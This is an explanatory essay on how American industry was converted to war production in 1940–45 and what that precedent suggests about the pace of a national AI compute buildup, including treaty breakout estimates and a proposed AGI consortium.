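# The conversion of American industry in the Second World War as a precedent for a rapid AI buildup

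## What is being compared, and why does the speed of mobilization matter for AI?

Between 1940 and 1943 the United States converted a largely civilian manufacturing economy to making weapons. This is the best-known American case of industrial mobilization, the redirection of a country's factories, labour and materials to one national purpose. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite it as evidence of how fast the country could expand its computing power, or its output of robots, if the government decided it had to. Military historians and defense analysts have disagreed for decades about what the episode proves.

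From July 1940 to July 1945, American plants built 296,429 aircraft and 88,410 tanks, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026). The official table reprinted in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) gives the same number of aircraft but 86,333 tanks. Aircraft production rose steeply, from 921 warplanes in 1939, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, to 23,240 aircraft in the 18 months from July 1940 and 96,318 in 1944 alone. By 1944 more than half the workers in manufacturing, mining and construction were on military contracts, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, and the United States made roughly 60 percent of all Allied combat munitions. A federal agency, the War Production Board (WPB), directed the effort from January 1942.

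### What an AI buildup consists of

An AI buildup means expanding compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems. Compute requires heavy equipment, whose parts come from different companies in different countries.

AI accelerators are chips designed for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators on sale, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, chiefly in Taiwan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside each accelerator feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. Advanced packaging joins the accelerator and the memory into one closely connected unit, and TSMC does most of this work too. Data centres house, power, connect and cool thousands of the finished units. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the developers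 who lease space to them build most of the large data centres in the United States. Electricity comes from utilities, independent power companies and, increasingly, gas turbines that data-centre owners install on site.

In 1942 the American president could give orders to nearly every plant that contributed to an American tank, but today most of the plants that make advanced chips and memory are under the jurisdiction of other governments.

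### Three things that "AI mobilization" can mean

A government could quickly reassign existing accelerators from answering customers' questions to training a new model, or to military or scientific work. The closest wartime parallel is conversion, the change of an existing civilian plant to a different, usually military, product. Conversion was slower because a car factory needed new machine tools, a new layout and retrained workers before it could make tank parts, whereas an accelerator needs different software and perhaps better network links. A reasonable guess is that many reassignments would take weeks. But reassignment adds no chips, and whatever the existing ones were doing before has to stop.

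The wartime record is most useful for thinking about how to make more chips and data centres, because it shows how long new factories take to raise output when money is no longer the main obstacle. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, distinguishes a surge, which squeezes more out of existing factories, from a mobilization, which spends first on new ones. American officials chose to mobilize. Between 1940 and 1942 the government put over $14 billion into new defense factories. Building them competed with current weapons production for scarce resources, and deliveries of most munitions peaked only in late 1943 and 1944. Hacker regards this as an implicit choice of military strategy, since it meant that American forces could not fight at full capacity until late 1943. A crash program of chip factories and power stations would also sacrifice present output for later output. It probably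 could not come close to the wartime timetable, because the average shell-loading plant took nine months to build and no one has built a leading-edge chip factory that quickly.

In its most ambitious sense, an AI buildup means using AI to multiply robots and factories. AI systems would design and run plants, the plants would make robots, and the robots would build more plants. Nothing in the 1940s worked like this. Wartime growth relied on human workers. Gropman cites census figures showing that 8.1 million Americans were unemployed in 1940 and that the number of working women had risen by five million by 1944. The war can therefore give forecasters of robot production only a rough idea of how fast physical output has risen under pressure with human workers and managers.

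An argument about converting existing factories may not hold for building new ones or for commandeering equipment already in use. The speed with which Detroit converted to war production is weak evidence about how soon a new memory-chip plant could open. The time it takes to build such a plant also doesn't limit how quickly a government could commandeer the AI accelerators already in service.

### Who draws the comparison

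Most detailed studies of the conversion are about weapons production. Wanek, an Army captain, wanted to design a reserve of civilian manufacturers that could switch to defense work in a crisis, so he examined the car industry's wartime production of tanks. He thinks conversion could work again and would be cheaper than new construction, though it would cost much more than the $131 million so far proposed for such a reserve. Hacker, writing for the same think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, finds the wartime example more useful as an aspiration than as a model. The United States of 1940 had years to prepare before its most demanding campaigns, a homeland mostly safe from attack, vast supplies of raw materials, and the world's largest reserve of commercial factories to convert. Gropman had already rejected the word "miracle" in 1996. He argued that, given those advantages,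 American output was not remarkable even compared with other countries', and that Germany raised its productivity by more once it stopped planning for a short war.

Benson Pham applies the precedent to AI in *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in the *Hamiltonian Journal*. The title plays on "Arsenal of Democracy", Roosevelt's phrase for the United States as supplier of arms to the countries fighting Germany. Pham, who led a student chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines broadly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks without task-specific training. He argues that China is catching up with the United States, as its models were once years behind and are now months behind, and that America's leads in compute and private investment will not last on their own.

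Pham's case for government action rests mainly on infrastructure. According to the industry publications he cites, an AI server rack draws 70 to 80 kilowatts, compared with 8 to 15 in a traditional data centre, and a large new site in some places can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Transmission lines, nuclear licences and grid upgrades involve many jurisdictions and take longer than a private firm can plan for with confidence. Pham argues that no company has the incentive or the capacity to solve such problems for the whole industry, and that a company's return on investment doesn't include the national benefit of staying ahead of China.

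So Pham asks Congress to charter a National AGI Consortium. It would coordinate energy permits, grid connections and shared access to compute. It would also pay for research that no firm has reason to fund alone, such as evaluation standards and alignment tests, and run competitive procurement so that no one company captures the federally supported resources. Industry would hold a majority on the board and match federal money, which would arrive as projects met milestones. The consortium could not develop AGI products, and it would lapse unless Congress renewed it every five years. Pham names three precedents: the WPB; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded high-risk military research since 1958; and SEMATECH, a consortium in which fourteen chip firms and the Defense Department split a budget of $200 million a year to recover ground lost to Japan.

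Pham responds to three sets of critics. Libertarians say that officials lack the knowledge to allocate capital well. He answers that the consortium would clear obstacles and guarantee demand without choosing which firm builds AGI. Conservatives who accept the rivalry with China but doubt Washington's competence can point to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, because permitting rules and added policy conditions delayed its funding. Pham agrees and recommends audits, milestones and an expiry date. He considers the objection from public choice theory, the economic study of political self-interest, the most serious. It holds that a large program attracts firms that will bend it to their own profit. He replies that competitive contracts and frequent staff turnover would make that harder, and that the remaining risk must be weighed against the risk of doing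 nothing.

These are respectable answers, but they rely almost entirely on DARPA and SEMATECH. They mention the WPB only as an agency that closed when the war ended. This gap matters because the wartime evidence on private gain is awkward. Gropman reports that after-tax corporate profits, in constant dollars, had risen more than 100 percent by the height of the war, while labour's gain was 21 percent.

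Some of Pham's history also needs correcting. He lists William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors, among the leaders of the WPB, but Wanek recounts that Roosevelt removed Knudsen as head of production when he created the board. Pham credits the board with the system of government-owned, contractor-operated plants, but the Army began contracting for those in the summer of 1940, a year and a half before the board existed. His claim that roughly 90 percent of manufacturing had converted by 1944 is hard to reconcile with the fact that only somewhat more than half of the labour force was on military contracts, or with the rise in consumer spending that Gropman records.

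The larger difficulty is that Pham's consortium would lack the WPB's power. Roosevelt's earlier mobilization agencies also put industrialists in charge and relied heavily on persuasion, and carmakers kept making cars, though at a reduced rate by late 1941. The WPB then ordered an end to passenger-car production at its first meeting. The consortium could not issue such an order, so its authority looks more like that of the agencies the WPB replaced.

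### The Manhattan Project as the other model

The federal government has used a different wartime comparison. President Trump's executive order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the secret program that built the atomic bomb. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that officials compared the mission's scale to that of both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program.

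The Manhattan Project and the conversion of the economy happened at the same time, but they were different kinds of program. The bomb program had one customer and one product. It built most of its main plants new, at a few remote sites, and needed only a handful of working devices to succeed. It cost about $2 billion. The whole munitions program cost $183 billion, including almost $45 billion for aircraft, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. Conversion involved thousands of firms, and its success depended on how much they produced. It also affected ordinary life because it drew steel and labour away from civilian goods, and no government could have hidden the disappearance of new cars from showrooms.

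The Genesis Mission does not closely resemble either the atomic bomb project or the industrial conversion. The order tells the Energy Department to join its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-assisted research. A first demonstration, on at least one scientific problem, is due within 270 days. Funding is limited to what Congress has made available, and the order contains no power to direct private factories. Pham's complaint that Genesis is a scientific platform with no industrial program attached is fair. A secret project modelled on the bomb would most naturally start by gathering existing accelerators and researchers in a few guarded places. Multiplying the national stock of accelerators would take an effort more like the conversion, which was visible and involved many suppliers.

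### Why other governments need an estimate

That visibility matters because the speed of an American buildup also concerns other states. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the compute that each devotes to advanced AI. Either might later withdraw or cheat, then rapidly expand its AI capacity. Such an expansion is called breakout. The term comes from arms control, where a country's nuclear breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran tried to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more.

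A treaty partner wants a breakout to take longer than the partner needs to detect it and respond. If, for illustration, inspectors needed three months to notice a violation and China needed a further year to match the new capacity, an American breakout that took three years would leave a wide margin, and one that took six months would leave none. Reassigning existing compute would be the quickest route and give the least warning, and a treaty that restricted only new construction would miss it. New chip factories and power stations take longer to build and are hard to conceal.

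A rival with no treaty has to make the same estimate. If it wrongly thinks the United States could add capacity almost at once, it has a reason to race ahead or act early. If it wrongly thinks the process must take many years, it may fall behind before it starts to respond.

In 1940, American planners and industrial leaders expected mobilization to take 18 months, but Hacker notes that it took several years. It is also unclear which date to count from. When the United States entered the war in December 1941, the War Department had already completed 57 percent of its new plant construction. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the Army Air Forces history, attributes the later output of aircraft largely to the growth of capacity in 1940 and 1941. Munitions output peaked in late 1943, two years after Pearl Harbor but about three and a half years after May 1940, when Roosevelt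 called for 50,000 aircraft a year. A state that planned to leave an AI agreement could also prepare early, securing land, grid connections and half-finished buildings while it still kept to the agreement's limit.

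## How did Washington turn civilian industry to war production?

The United States did much of its early preparation in the defense period, from September 1939 to December 1941, when it rearmed without being at war. President Roosevelt set up a series of agencies in those years to steer industry, but none of them stopped car production in Detroit.

The War Department drafted mobilization plans throughout the 1930s. The last version, in 1939, proposed a single War Resources Administration to coordinate the whole economy once war began. Wanek writes that Roosevelt rejected the plan because he would not hand the economy to such a body or accept the political damage from imposing sweeping controls in peacetime. The plan also made no provision for the large buildup the country needed in 1940 and 1941, because its timetable began with a declaration of war.

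### From advice to orders

In late May 1940, as German armies overran France, Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission under a First World War law. It had seven advisers, among them William Knudsen for industrial production and the union leader Sidney Hillman for employment, but no chairman. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war administration, attributes the lack of a chairman to a shortage of public figures whom business, labour and everyone else would accept as neutral. The commission soon did more than advise, approving military contracts and reviewing firms' applications for tax relief on new defense plants. In October 1940 Roosevelt also gave it his new legal power to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. But it never used its authority to impose compulsory controls on private firms, and the Army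 and Navy continued to run priorities day to day.

The Office of Production Management (OPM) replaced the commission in January 1941, with Knudsen and Hillman jointly in charge. Gropman writes that its director could only advise the president, but *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, another chapter of the Budget Bureau's history, records that Roosevelt gave the office the power to compel suppliers to deliver Army and Navy orders first. Gropman's own account of what the office did supports the 'power to compel' version. In March 1941 it ordered aluminium producers to give preference to defense work, and in the following months it brought copper, steel, nickel and rubber under similar rules.

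The Office of Production Management (OPM) could not control how much the Army and Navy ordered or decide which civilian industries got the leftover materials. From April 1941, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, under the New Deal official Leon Henderson, allocated those materials among civilian industries. Henderson's office could decide that locomotive builders should have steel before other civilian users, but it had to rely on OPM to instruct the steel companies. Businessmen filled most of the key posts at OPM, while Henderson's staff came mainly from the civil service and universities. Although Henderson's staff were responsible for civilian supply, they constantly pressed to cut it so that factories could make more weapons.

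On 31 May 1941 Congress widened the president's powers, letting him give priority to subcontracts and the orders of friendly governments and allocate scarce materials throughout the economy. The law now allowed deep cuts in civilian production, but Roosevelt waited until 28 August to settle who would use the new power. The Budget Bureau's historians attribute part of the delay to a more urgent fight over keeping drafted soldiers in service. The House approved that extension on 12 August by 203 votes to 202. With Congress so evenly divided, Roosevelt could not be sure of being able to use his legal power to close a consumer industry.

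The Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, which Roosevelt created in August, decided how to divide materials among the armed forces, the Allies and civilians, and OPM carried out its decisions. Vice President Henry Wallace chaired the board, which brought together the officials with the largest claims on materials: the secretaries of war and the navy, Knudsen, Hillman, Henderson and the president's assistant for aid to the Allies. Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears, ran its daily business. He was therefore Knudsen's subordinate on the board but his superior when he passed its instructions to OPM.

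Even so, the new board was bolder than its predecessors. In October 1941 it stopped nonessential construction and told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products. It still had no authority over military buying. Gropman adds that officials who lost an argument there could appeal to a department secretary and finally to Roosevelt.

Pearl Harbor removed most of the political obstacles. On 16 January 1942 Roosevelt created the WPB, which inherited the powers of OPM and the allocations board and gained more under new wartime laws. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, also from the Budget Bureau's history, notes that these powers belonged to the chairman, Nelson, and that the other members only advised him. Nelson could ban the manufacture of a product and decide which factories received metal. He also had the authority to take control of military purchasing, but he gave most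 of that authority away within months.

### The end of civilian car production

Carmakers were the obvious first target because in 1940 they used more steel, rubber, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry, and only 8 percent of their workers were on defense jobs. On 17 April 1941 Knudsen called the companies together and proposed that they cut passenger-car output by 20 percent for six months, starting in August. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler accepted cuts of 21.5 percent and medium-sized firms 15 percent, while the smallest were exempt. Wanek points out that the companies measured the cut against twelve months of record production, so they lost few sales.

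Henderson thought this was far too little. In July his office announced a compulsory 50 percent cut without consulting OPM. After the two agencies quarreled, Knudsen announced a compulsory 43 percent cut for the year from August 1941 to July 1942.

Officials at the Office of Production Management (OPM) held back from cutting car production because they feared that carmakers would lay off workers before defense contracts could employ them, and because they did not know how much the armed forces would need in total. The carmakers also warned of layoffs. They had an interest in doing so, but the concern was reasonable, since closing an assembly line saves steel at once, while its workers may wait months for a new munitions plant to open. As a result of OPM's caution, carmakers kept using metal and machine tools, the powered machines that shape metal parts, through the second half of 1941.

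The War Production Board's ban on making passenger cars took effect once companies had filled their January 1942 quotas. The auto industry's defense work rose by 46 percent in the next two months, and Wanek reports that about 95 percent of the industry was doing defense work by July. The ban was the most prominent of the government's curtailment orders, which limited or stopped the production of civilian goods. By the end of 1942, roughly 60 of these orders covered nearly 1,000 consumer products.

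A curtailment order required a company to stop making a product but did not specify what to make instead. Nelson still left much of that to private initiative. At a conference in February 1942, he told trade-press editors that Washington could do only a small part of the work of matching idle machines to military needs, according to the transcript published as the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942). He said manufacturers would have to look for contracts as they had once looked for customers, and large contractors would have to find and teach subcontractors. Another speaker cited a maker of orange squeezers that had turned to gauges, a maker of hair curlers that had turned to clamps for aircraft factories, and a fishnet mill that had turned to camouflage nets.

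Officials at the conference also warned that many firms would probably not survive without military work. The government put severe but indirect pressure on a typewriter company. It could cut off the company's metal and stop it from making typewriters, leaving military contracts as the best way to stay open.

### Who paid for the plants

Before Pearl Harbor, when carmakers could still refuse, the government had to make defense work attractive. Car sales had nearly doubled between 1938 and 1941. Military work required new tools and factories that would be of little use after the war, and if peace came early, a company that had paid for them might never recover its money. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in a remark quoted by Gropman that the government in a capitalist country had to "let business make money out of the process or business won't work."

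One method was for the government to own the factories. The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), founded in August 1940, was a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal lending agency of the Depression years. A manufacturer typically worked out what plant it needed, and the DPC paid for the buildings and machine tools, kept the title and leased them to the manufacturer. The lease often included an option to buy the plant after the war. If the plant had no commercial use by then, taxpayers bore the loss.

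The Army and Navy also paid for plants directly. These plants and many of the leased factories were government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). Chrysler ran some of the best-known, including a tank plant outside Detroit, for which the Army paid about $20 million, and a Chicago factory where its Dodge division made engines for B-29 bombers, on which the Defense Plant Corporation spent more than $100 million. Companies that preferred to own their new plants could deduct the cost from taxable income over five years, much faster than usual, which reduced their risk but did not eliminate it.

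The government took on the risk that production would cost more than expected by using cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Under these contracts, it repaid a firm's allowable costs and added a fee agreed in advance. Suppose a carmaker estimated that an order would cost $10 million and negotiated a fee of $500,000. If the work cost $12 million, the government paid $12.5 million, and the carmaker still earned $500,000. With a fee set as a percentage of the final bill, the firm could have earned more by running up costs. The fixed fee removed that incentive but gave the firm little reason to hold costs down.

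The bargain was defensible for a product that no one had yet made in quantity. Neither an Army buyer nor a car company could know in 1940 what a tank would cost on an assembly line, so a fixed price would have been a guess that could ruin the company or overpay it. But generous terms could not relieve shortages of steel and machine tools. By 1942 the government had placed so many orders, and made them so safe to accept, that the supply of materials limited production more than companies' willingness to take orders did.

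### Why priority ratings failed

The government first allocated materials by priority. From June 1940 the Army and Navy Munitions Board gave military contracts priority ratings, and suppliers had to fill an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2, so a steel mill would supply a tank factory before a toaster factory.

Nobody limited how many contracts could get the top priority rating, A-1. A procurement officer who stamped a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it ran late, so officers stamped A-1 on almost everything. Prime contractors could pass ratings on to their suppliers, and they also used A-1 for almost everything. Officials then split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. When too many contracts held the highest of these grades, officials added AA ratings above them, and later AAA.

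Adding more grades could not solve the problem, because a rating gave a firm a place in the queue but did not guarantee it any particular amount of metal. Suppose a mill had 100 tons of plate and top-rated orders for 150. Some customers would get their full orders and others nothing, even if one of those left out needed only five tons to finish a ship. Every buyer therefore had reason to order early and to order too much. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes an A-1 rating as having become little more than a "hunting license" for materials.

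The planners also worked from poor figures. Gropman reports that the Munitions Board estimated that supporting an army of four million for two years would take 25,000 tons of copper, when the real requirement was nearly a million tons. *Full Tide of War*, the part of the Budget Bureau's history on the later war years, reports that by the summer and autumn of 1942 scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines had shut down for short periods because materials stopped arriving.

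The WPB's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which it tried out from December 1941 and made compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors in late 1942. Each manufacturer reported all its orders, its stocks and the materials it needed. The WPB added up the reports, compared the total with expected supply, and told each plant how much it could buy. The reports gave Washington its first view of the whole economy and exposed large hoards of unused material. But the WPB had too few staff to judge the needs of thousands of factories, and the Army and some large industrialists fought the plan from the start.

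### The feasibility dispute

No method of rationing could have satisfied the armed forces in 1942, because their combined demands exceeded what the economy could produce. Economists at the WPB recognized this early. Nelson had set up a small Planning Committee under Robert Nathan, with a research staff headed by Simon Kuznets, who had done much to develop the measurement of national income. At the committee's first meeting, recorded in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), Nathan presented an analysis that expressed the munitions program in dollars, raw materials and labour and compared it with national income. According to the analysis, the United States could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105 to $110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, out of about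 $125 billion.

Schedules for 1942 had already reached $47 billion, and Nelson decided to aim for that figure despite the economists' estimate of $40 billion. The services wanted still more. *Full Tide of War* puts their combined programs for the year at about $60 billion. American industry ended 1942 roughly 10 percent above the economists' estimate, which was therefore slightly low but much closer than the services' figure.

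Nathan's committee argued that an impossible target reduced useful output, because firms finished the easy items and fell behind on the hard ones that were needed with them. The Budget Bureau's historians report that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. They also describe supply officers who pressed in 1942 for goods that would have sat in storage for two years. Using steel and valves for those goods delayed equipment that the Army turned out to need for its landings in North Africa. An AI program that started more data centres than its suppliers could equip with transformers and memory chips might likewise finish fewer of them than a smaller program would.

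The dispute came to a head over the services' requests for 1943, which totalled $110 billion by Wanek's account and $115 billion in the report that Nathan presented to the WPB on 6 October 1942. Nathan told the board that the requests were impossible to meet. He also asked for a new body to weigh strategy, economics and politics together and set one program. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, rejected both the committee's analysis and the proposed body. At later meetings generals, admirals and under secretaries defended their programs and demanded that the WPB cut civilian goods instead.

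With Roosevelt's backing, Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to revise the whole program, and several rounds of cuts brought the 1943 total down to about $80 billion. The Army's supply program for 1942 had already shrunk in a similar way. It stood at $62 billion in February, fell to $38 billion by the end of May, rose to $40 billion in September and dropped to $31 billion in November, which was close to what the Army actually received.

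Nathan never got the supreme authority he had sought. He and Kuznets could not cancel contracts, and the military made the cuts itself. But the services gave up more than a quarter of what they had requested for 1943, which they had shown no sign of doing before the WPB presented its calculations.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

With the totals coming down, the WPB could ration metal in fixed quantities. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the WPB from the Munitions Board in September 1942, devised the Controlled Materials Plan. British officials advised him, and their steel allocations were one of the plan's models. Nelson announced the plan on 2 November. It took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July.

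The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Eberstadt reasoned that almost every weapon contained at least one of these, so a service that received a fixed amount of them would have to fit the rest of its program to that amount. The agencies that applied for metal were called claimants. There were seven at first, including the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and an office for civilian supply. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) counted fourteen by the time the plan was fully in force.

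To get steel for tanks and its other programs, the War Department estimated how much it would need in a coming quarter and sent the figure to the War Production Board (WPB). A WPB committee then compared the requests from all agencies with the mills' expected output. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel against an expected supply of about 15.4 million, and the WPB allotted them 16.9 million. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that the WPB probably allotted more than the expected supply to keep the mills under pressure.

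The War Department then had to fit its programs within its share. Suppose it allotted 10,000 tons of steel to a tank builder. The builder would receive an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, that identified the program and the month. It might use 7,000 tons to order armour plate and pass 3,000 to the firm that made its transmissions. That firm might keep 2,000 and pass the last 1,000 to a forge that made the gears. The forge would write the allotment number on its order to a steel mill, which would fill the order and report the shipment to the WPB.

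A contractor could pass on only as much steel as it had received, whereas it could issue A-1 ratings without limit. Anyone who cheated faced a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Because metal was allotted along with contracts, the War Production Board (WPB) no longer had to study each factory's needs. Makers of goods with many different customers did not fit into any one chain of contracts, so they applied to the WPB directly. The WPB's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) listed these "Class B" products and required a separate application for many classes of them.

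Parts were scarce as well as metal. A shipyard might have all the steel it needed but no valves or motors. Many manufacturers of such parts still worked from priority ratings and filled equally rated orders by date, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for a ship that was a year from launching while an urgent Army order waited. Before the winter of 1942–43, the WPB had begun to schedule the production and distribution of a few scarce components, such as compressors and machine tools. An order of February 1943 set common rules for this scheduling and extended it to more components. The WPB could freeze the schedules it approved so that no customer could have its order moved ahead of others.

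Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that Eberstadt's plan came too late to be the turning point of the production war, as many historians have treated it. On the WPB's monthly index, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. In their statistical tests, growth in total output sped up around January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no acceleration when the plan took effect. They also found that claimants did not use all the metal they received. In the third quarter of 1943, claimants passed only 93 percent of their carbon steel on to contractors, which suggests that the worst shortages were over. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to the California gold rush. In their view, output rose mainly because factories begun earlier were finished, and a good deal of the coordination happened through ordinary markets.

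Their evidence is strong against the claim that the plan itself produced the surge, but weaker against wartime direction in general. The jump in January 1942 came just after Pearl Harbor, in the same month that the government founded the War Production Board and decided to end car production, so monthly figures cannot separate the effects of military demand from those of government orders. The tests also do not show what would have happened if the services had kept seeking $110 billion of goods in 1943.

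### How much did the board control?

*Full Tide of War* judges the whole system of controls an extraordinary success, and there is a good case that the War Production Board directed the economy effectively. It did three things that no earlier agency had come close to doing: it closed the country's largest consumer industry within weeks, persuaded the armed forces to accept a smaller program, and eventually matched their claims on basic metals to what the mills could supply.

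One argument against the War Production Board (WPB) is that it never controlled what the military bought. Early in 1942 its chairman, Donald Nelson, agreed that the Army and Navy could place orders without the board's prior approval. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think he may have had little choice, because he had no staff able to review so many contracts. But the agreement deprived him of his best means of controlling production, and the services kept adding orders that his economists then had to persuade them to reduce. When Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, joined the WPB in September 1942 to take charge of production schedules, he spent months fighting the military for authority that Nelson had given up. They eventually agreed that Wilson could direct the schedules but had to issue his instructions through the services.

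The Controlled Materials Plan gave the armed forces more discretion by letting them decide which contractors got the metal. Officers also sat on the War Production Board's main committees and worked in offices throughout the agency. But civilians kept the final say. Military leaders repeatedly sought control of the whole economy, and Roosevelt and Congress refused each time.

Gropman faults the War Production Board (WPB) for the same weakness as the agencies before it, which was that it could not enforce its decisions against another powerful department. Only Roosevelt could settle such disputes, and he was busy with the war. Inside the WPB, Eberstadt and Wilson fought for control of the same divisions until Nelson dismissed Eberstadt in February 1943, before Eberstadt's plan had taken effect.

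The WPB was strongest at restricting civilian production. It could stop a company from making refrigerators by refusing it steel, but it had to bargain with the Army over how many tanks to build. Roosevelt did not put a single official over all the agencies until May 1943, when munitions production was within a few months of its peak. He chose James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice, to head the new Office of War Mobilization.

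## How much of the car industry could be converted?

Carmakers did their war work partly in factories that had made cars and partly in new factories that the government paid for. Strictly, only the reuse of old factories is conversion, though popular accounts often use the word for both. The more of the war work the old factories did, the better Detroit supports the claim that a country can turn its existing factories to an urgent new product.

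Before the ban on car production, officials, unions and companies disagreed about how much of the industry could be converted. Wanek reports early estimates of 15 to 50 percent of plant capacity, with the carmakers' own at the low end. By October 1941 the companies planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new government plants and only 38 percent in converted ones. Yet by July 1942 about 95 percent of the industry was doing defense work.

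These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The early estimates measure how much of the existing plant could make any military product. The October split shows where the companies expected to carry out the contracts they then held. The July figure covers work in both old and new plants, and it was so high largely because the government had banned carmaking. Suppose a carmaker can adapt only half of its old factory, and does $38 million of defense work there and $62 million in a new government plant. Once it can no longer make cars, all its work is for defense, even though half the old factory is idle and most of the defense work is done in the new plant.

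The October split also reflects plans the companies made while their old factories were still building cars. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* dates serious conversion of car plants to the months after Pearl Harbor, so the share of work done in old plants probably rose in 1942.

Workers were easier to redirect than machinery. Time magazine reported during the war that Detroit had 505,000 people making arms, more than the 498,000 it had employed at its peak in 1941. It also reported alarm in Detroit at rumours that the government would scrap the industry's dies, the steel forms that pressed car parts into shape. The dies were useful to the military mainly as nickel steel. They were valued at $60 million, but according to Time they were worth far more to companies that wanted to resume making cars quickly after the war.

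### What old car plants could make

Trucks and jeeps were the easiest products for the car industry because they resembled what its factories already made. According to the Army Air Forces history, motor vehicles and their parts made up more than 70 percent of the industry's munitions output in 1940 and more than 56 percent in 1941, and making them required little or no conversion. The industry's early deliveries are therefore poor evidence that it could quickly learn to make unfamiliar products.

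Aircraft engines were harder for car companies to make because they required greater precision than car engines and many machines that no car plant had. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools. Packard converted an unused factory in Detroit, while Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new ones. Converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took roughly 23 months, about as long as building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took about as long to make as the building did. Even so, car firms working under licence from aircraft-engine companies produced more than half of all the engine horsepower delivered between 1940 and 1945.

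Old plants could also make parts of aircraft. In the first bomber program, Chrysler, Hudson and the Fisher Body division of General Motors agreed to make sections that aircraft companies would join elsewhere. Final assembly needed far more room. An official at the War Production Board's conference in February 1942 said it required 500,000 to 2 million square feet, depending on the aircraft. The Air Corps had judged in 1940 that car factories would need extensive alterations to have enough space and clearance. Ford therefore assembled its B-24 heavy bombers at Willow Run, a huge new plant west of Detroit.

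Outside the established aircraft industry, only Ford and General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division assembled planes on a large scale. Eastern used former car and parts factories on the East Coast to build single-engine planes for the Navy. Its record suggests that car plants could build whole aircraft if the aircraft were small enough.

Tanks needed strong floors, heavy lifting equipment and a different factory layout from cars. Knudsen preferred new plants for them, partly because he did not yet want to interrupt car production. Two government-owned plants, Chrysler's Detroit Tank Arsenal and one run by Fisher Body, made 35,371 tanks, or 40 percent of the American total. But the Detroit arsenal came to do mainly final assembly, with many parts made elsewhere, so a single tank might contain work from dozens of converted factories.

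### Did the carmakers understate what they could convert?

The argument over how much of the car industry could be converted became public in December 1940, when Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, proposed that the industry build 500 fighter planes a day. He argued that half the industry's capacity was unused and that the companies could pool it without making fewer cars. *Conversion*, an early 1942 booklet from the government's Office for Emergency Management, explained that this depended on the companies keeping the same car models and losing no time to annual retooling.

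During that debate the carmakers said only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry said 50 percent. By June 1942 the car industry had converted 66 percent.

Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later told a Senate committee led by Harry Truman that the carmakers had supplied inaccurate figures early on, and that the government could otherwise have converted more of the industry. The committee observed that the companies revised their view of their factories only after the government had made car production impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the companies deliberately misled officials.

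Carmakers had a motive to give a low estimate of convertibility, because car sales were booming and a low estimate strengthened the case for letting them keep their factories while the government paid for others. The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) spent $767 million on War Department plants tied to carmakers. General Oliver Echols, who managed aircraft procurement for the Air Corps, complained that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler insisted on new facilities while weaker companies such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige had idle machines that could have been used for subcontracts.

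Competition gave even a willing company a reason to hold back. If Buick converted its factory while Chrysler went on making cars, Buick could lose customers it might never win back. By early 1941, the Air Corps and the Office of Production Management had concluded that no carmaker would convert its existing plants unless all its competitors did the same. The government could solve that problem with a compulsory order, but not with a more honest survey of machinery.

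There were also sound technical reasons for caution. American car plants relied on machines that each performed one operation on one part very quickly. British carmakers made fewer cars and had bought more general-purpose machines, so the Office for Emergency Management judged their plants much easier to convert. It estimated that a quarter of the American industry's facilities already made military vehicles and another quarter were too specialized for any war work. The remaining half needed extensive retooling and additional machines for work the old ones could not do.

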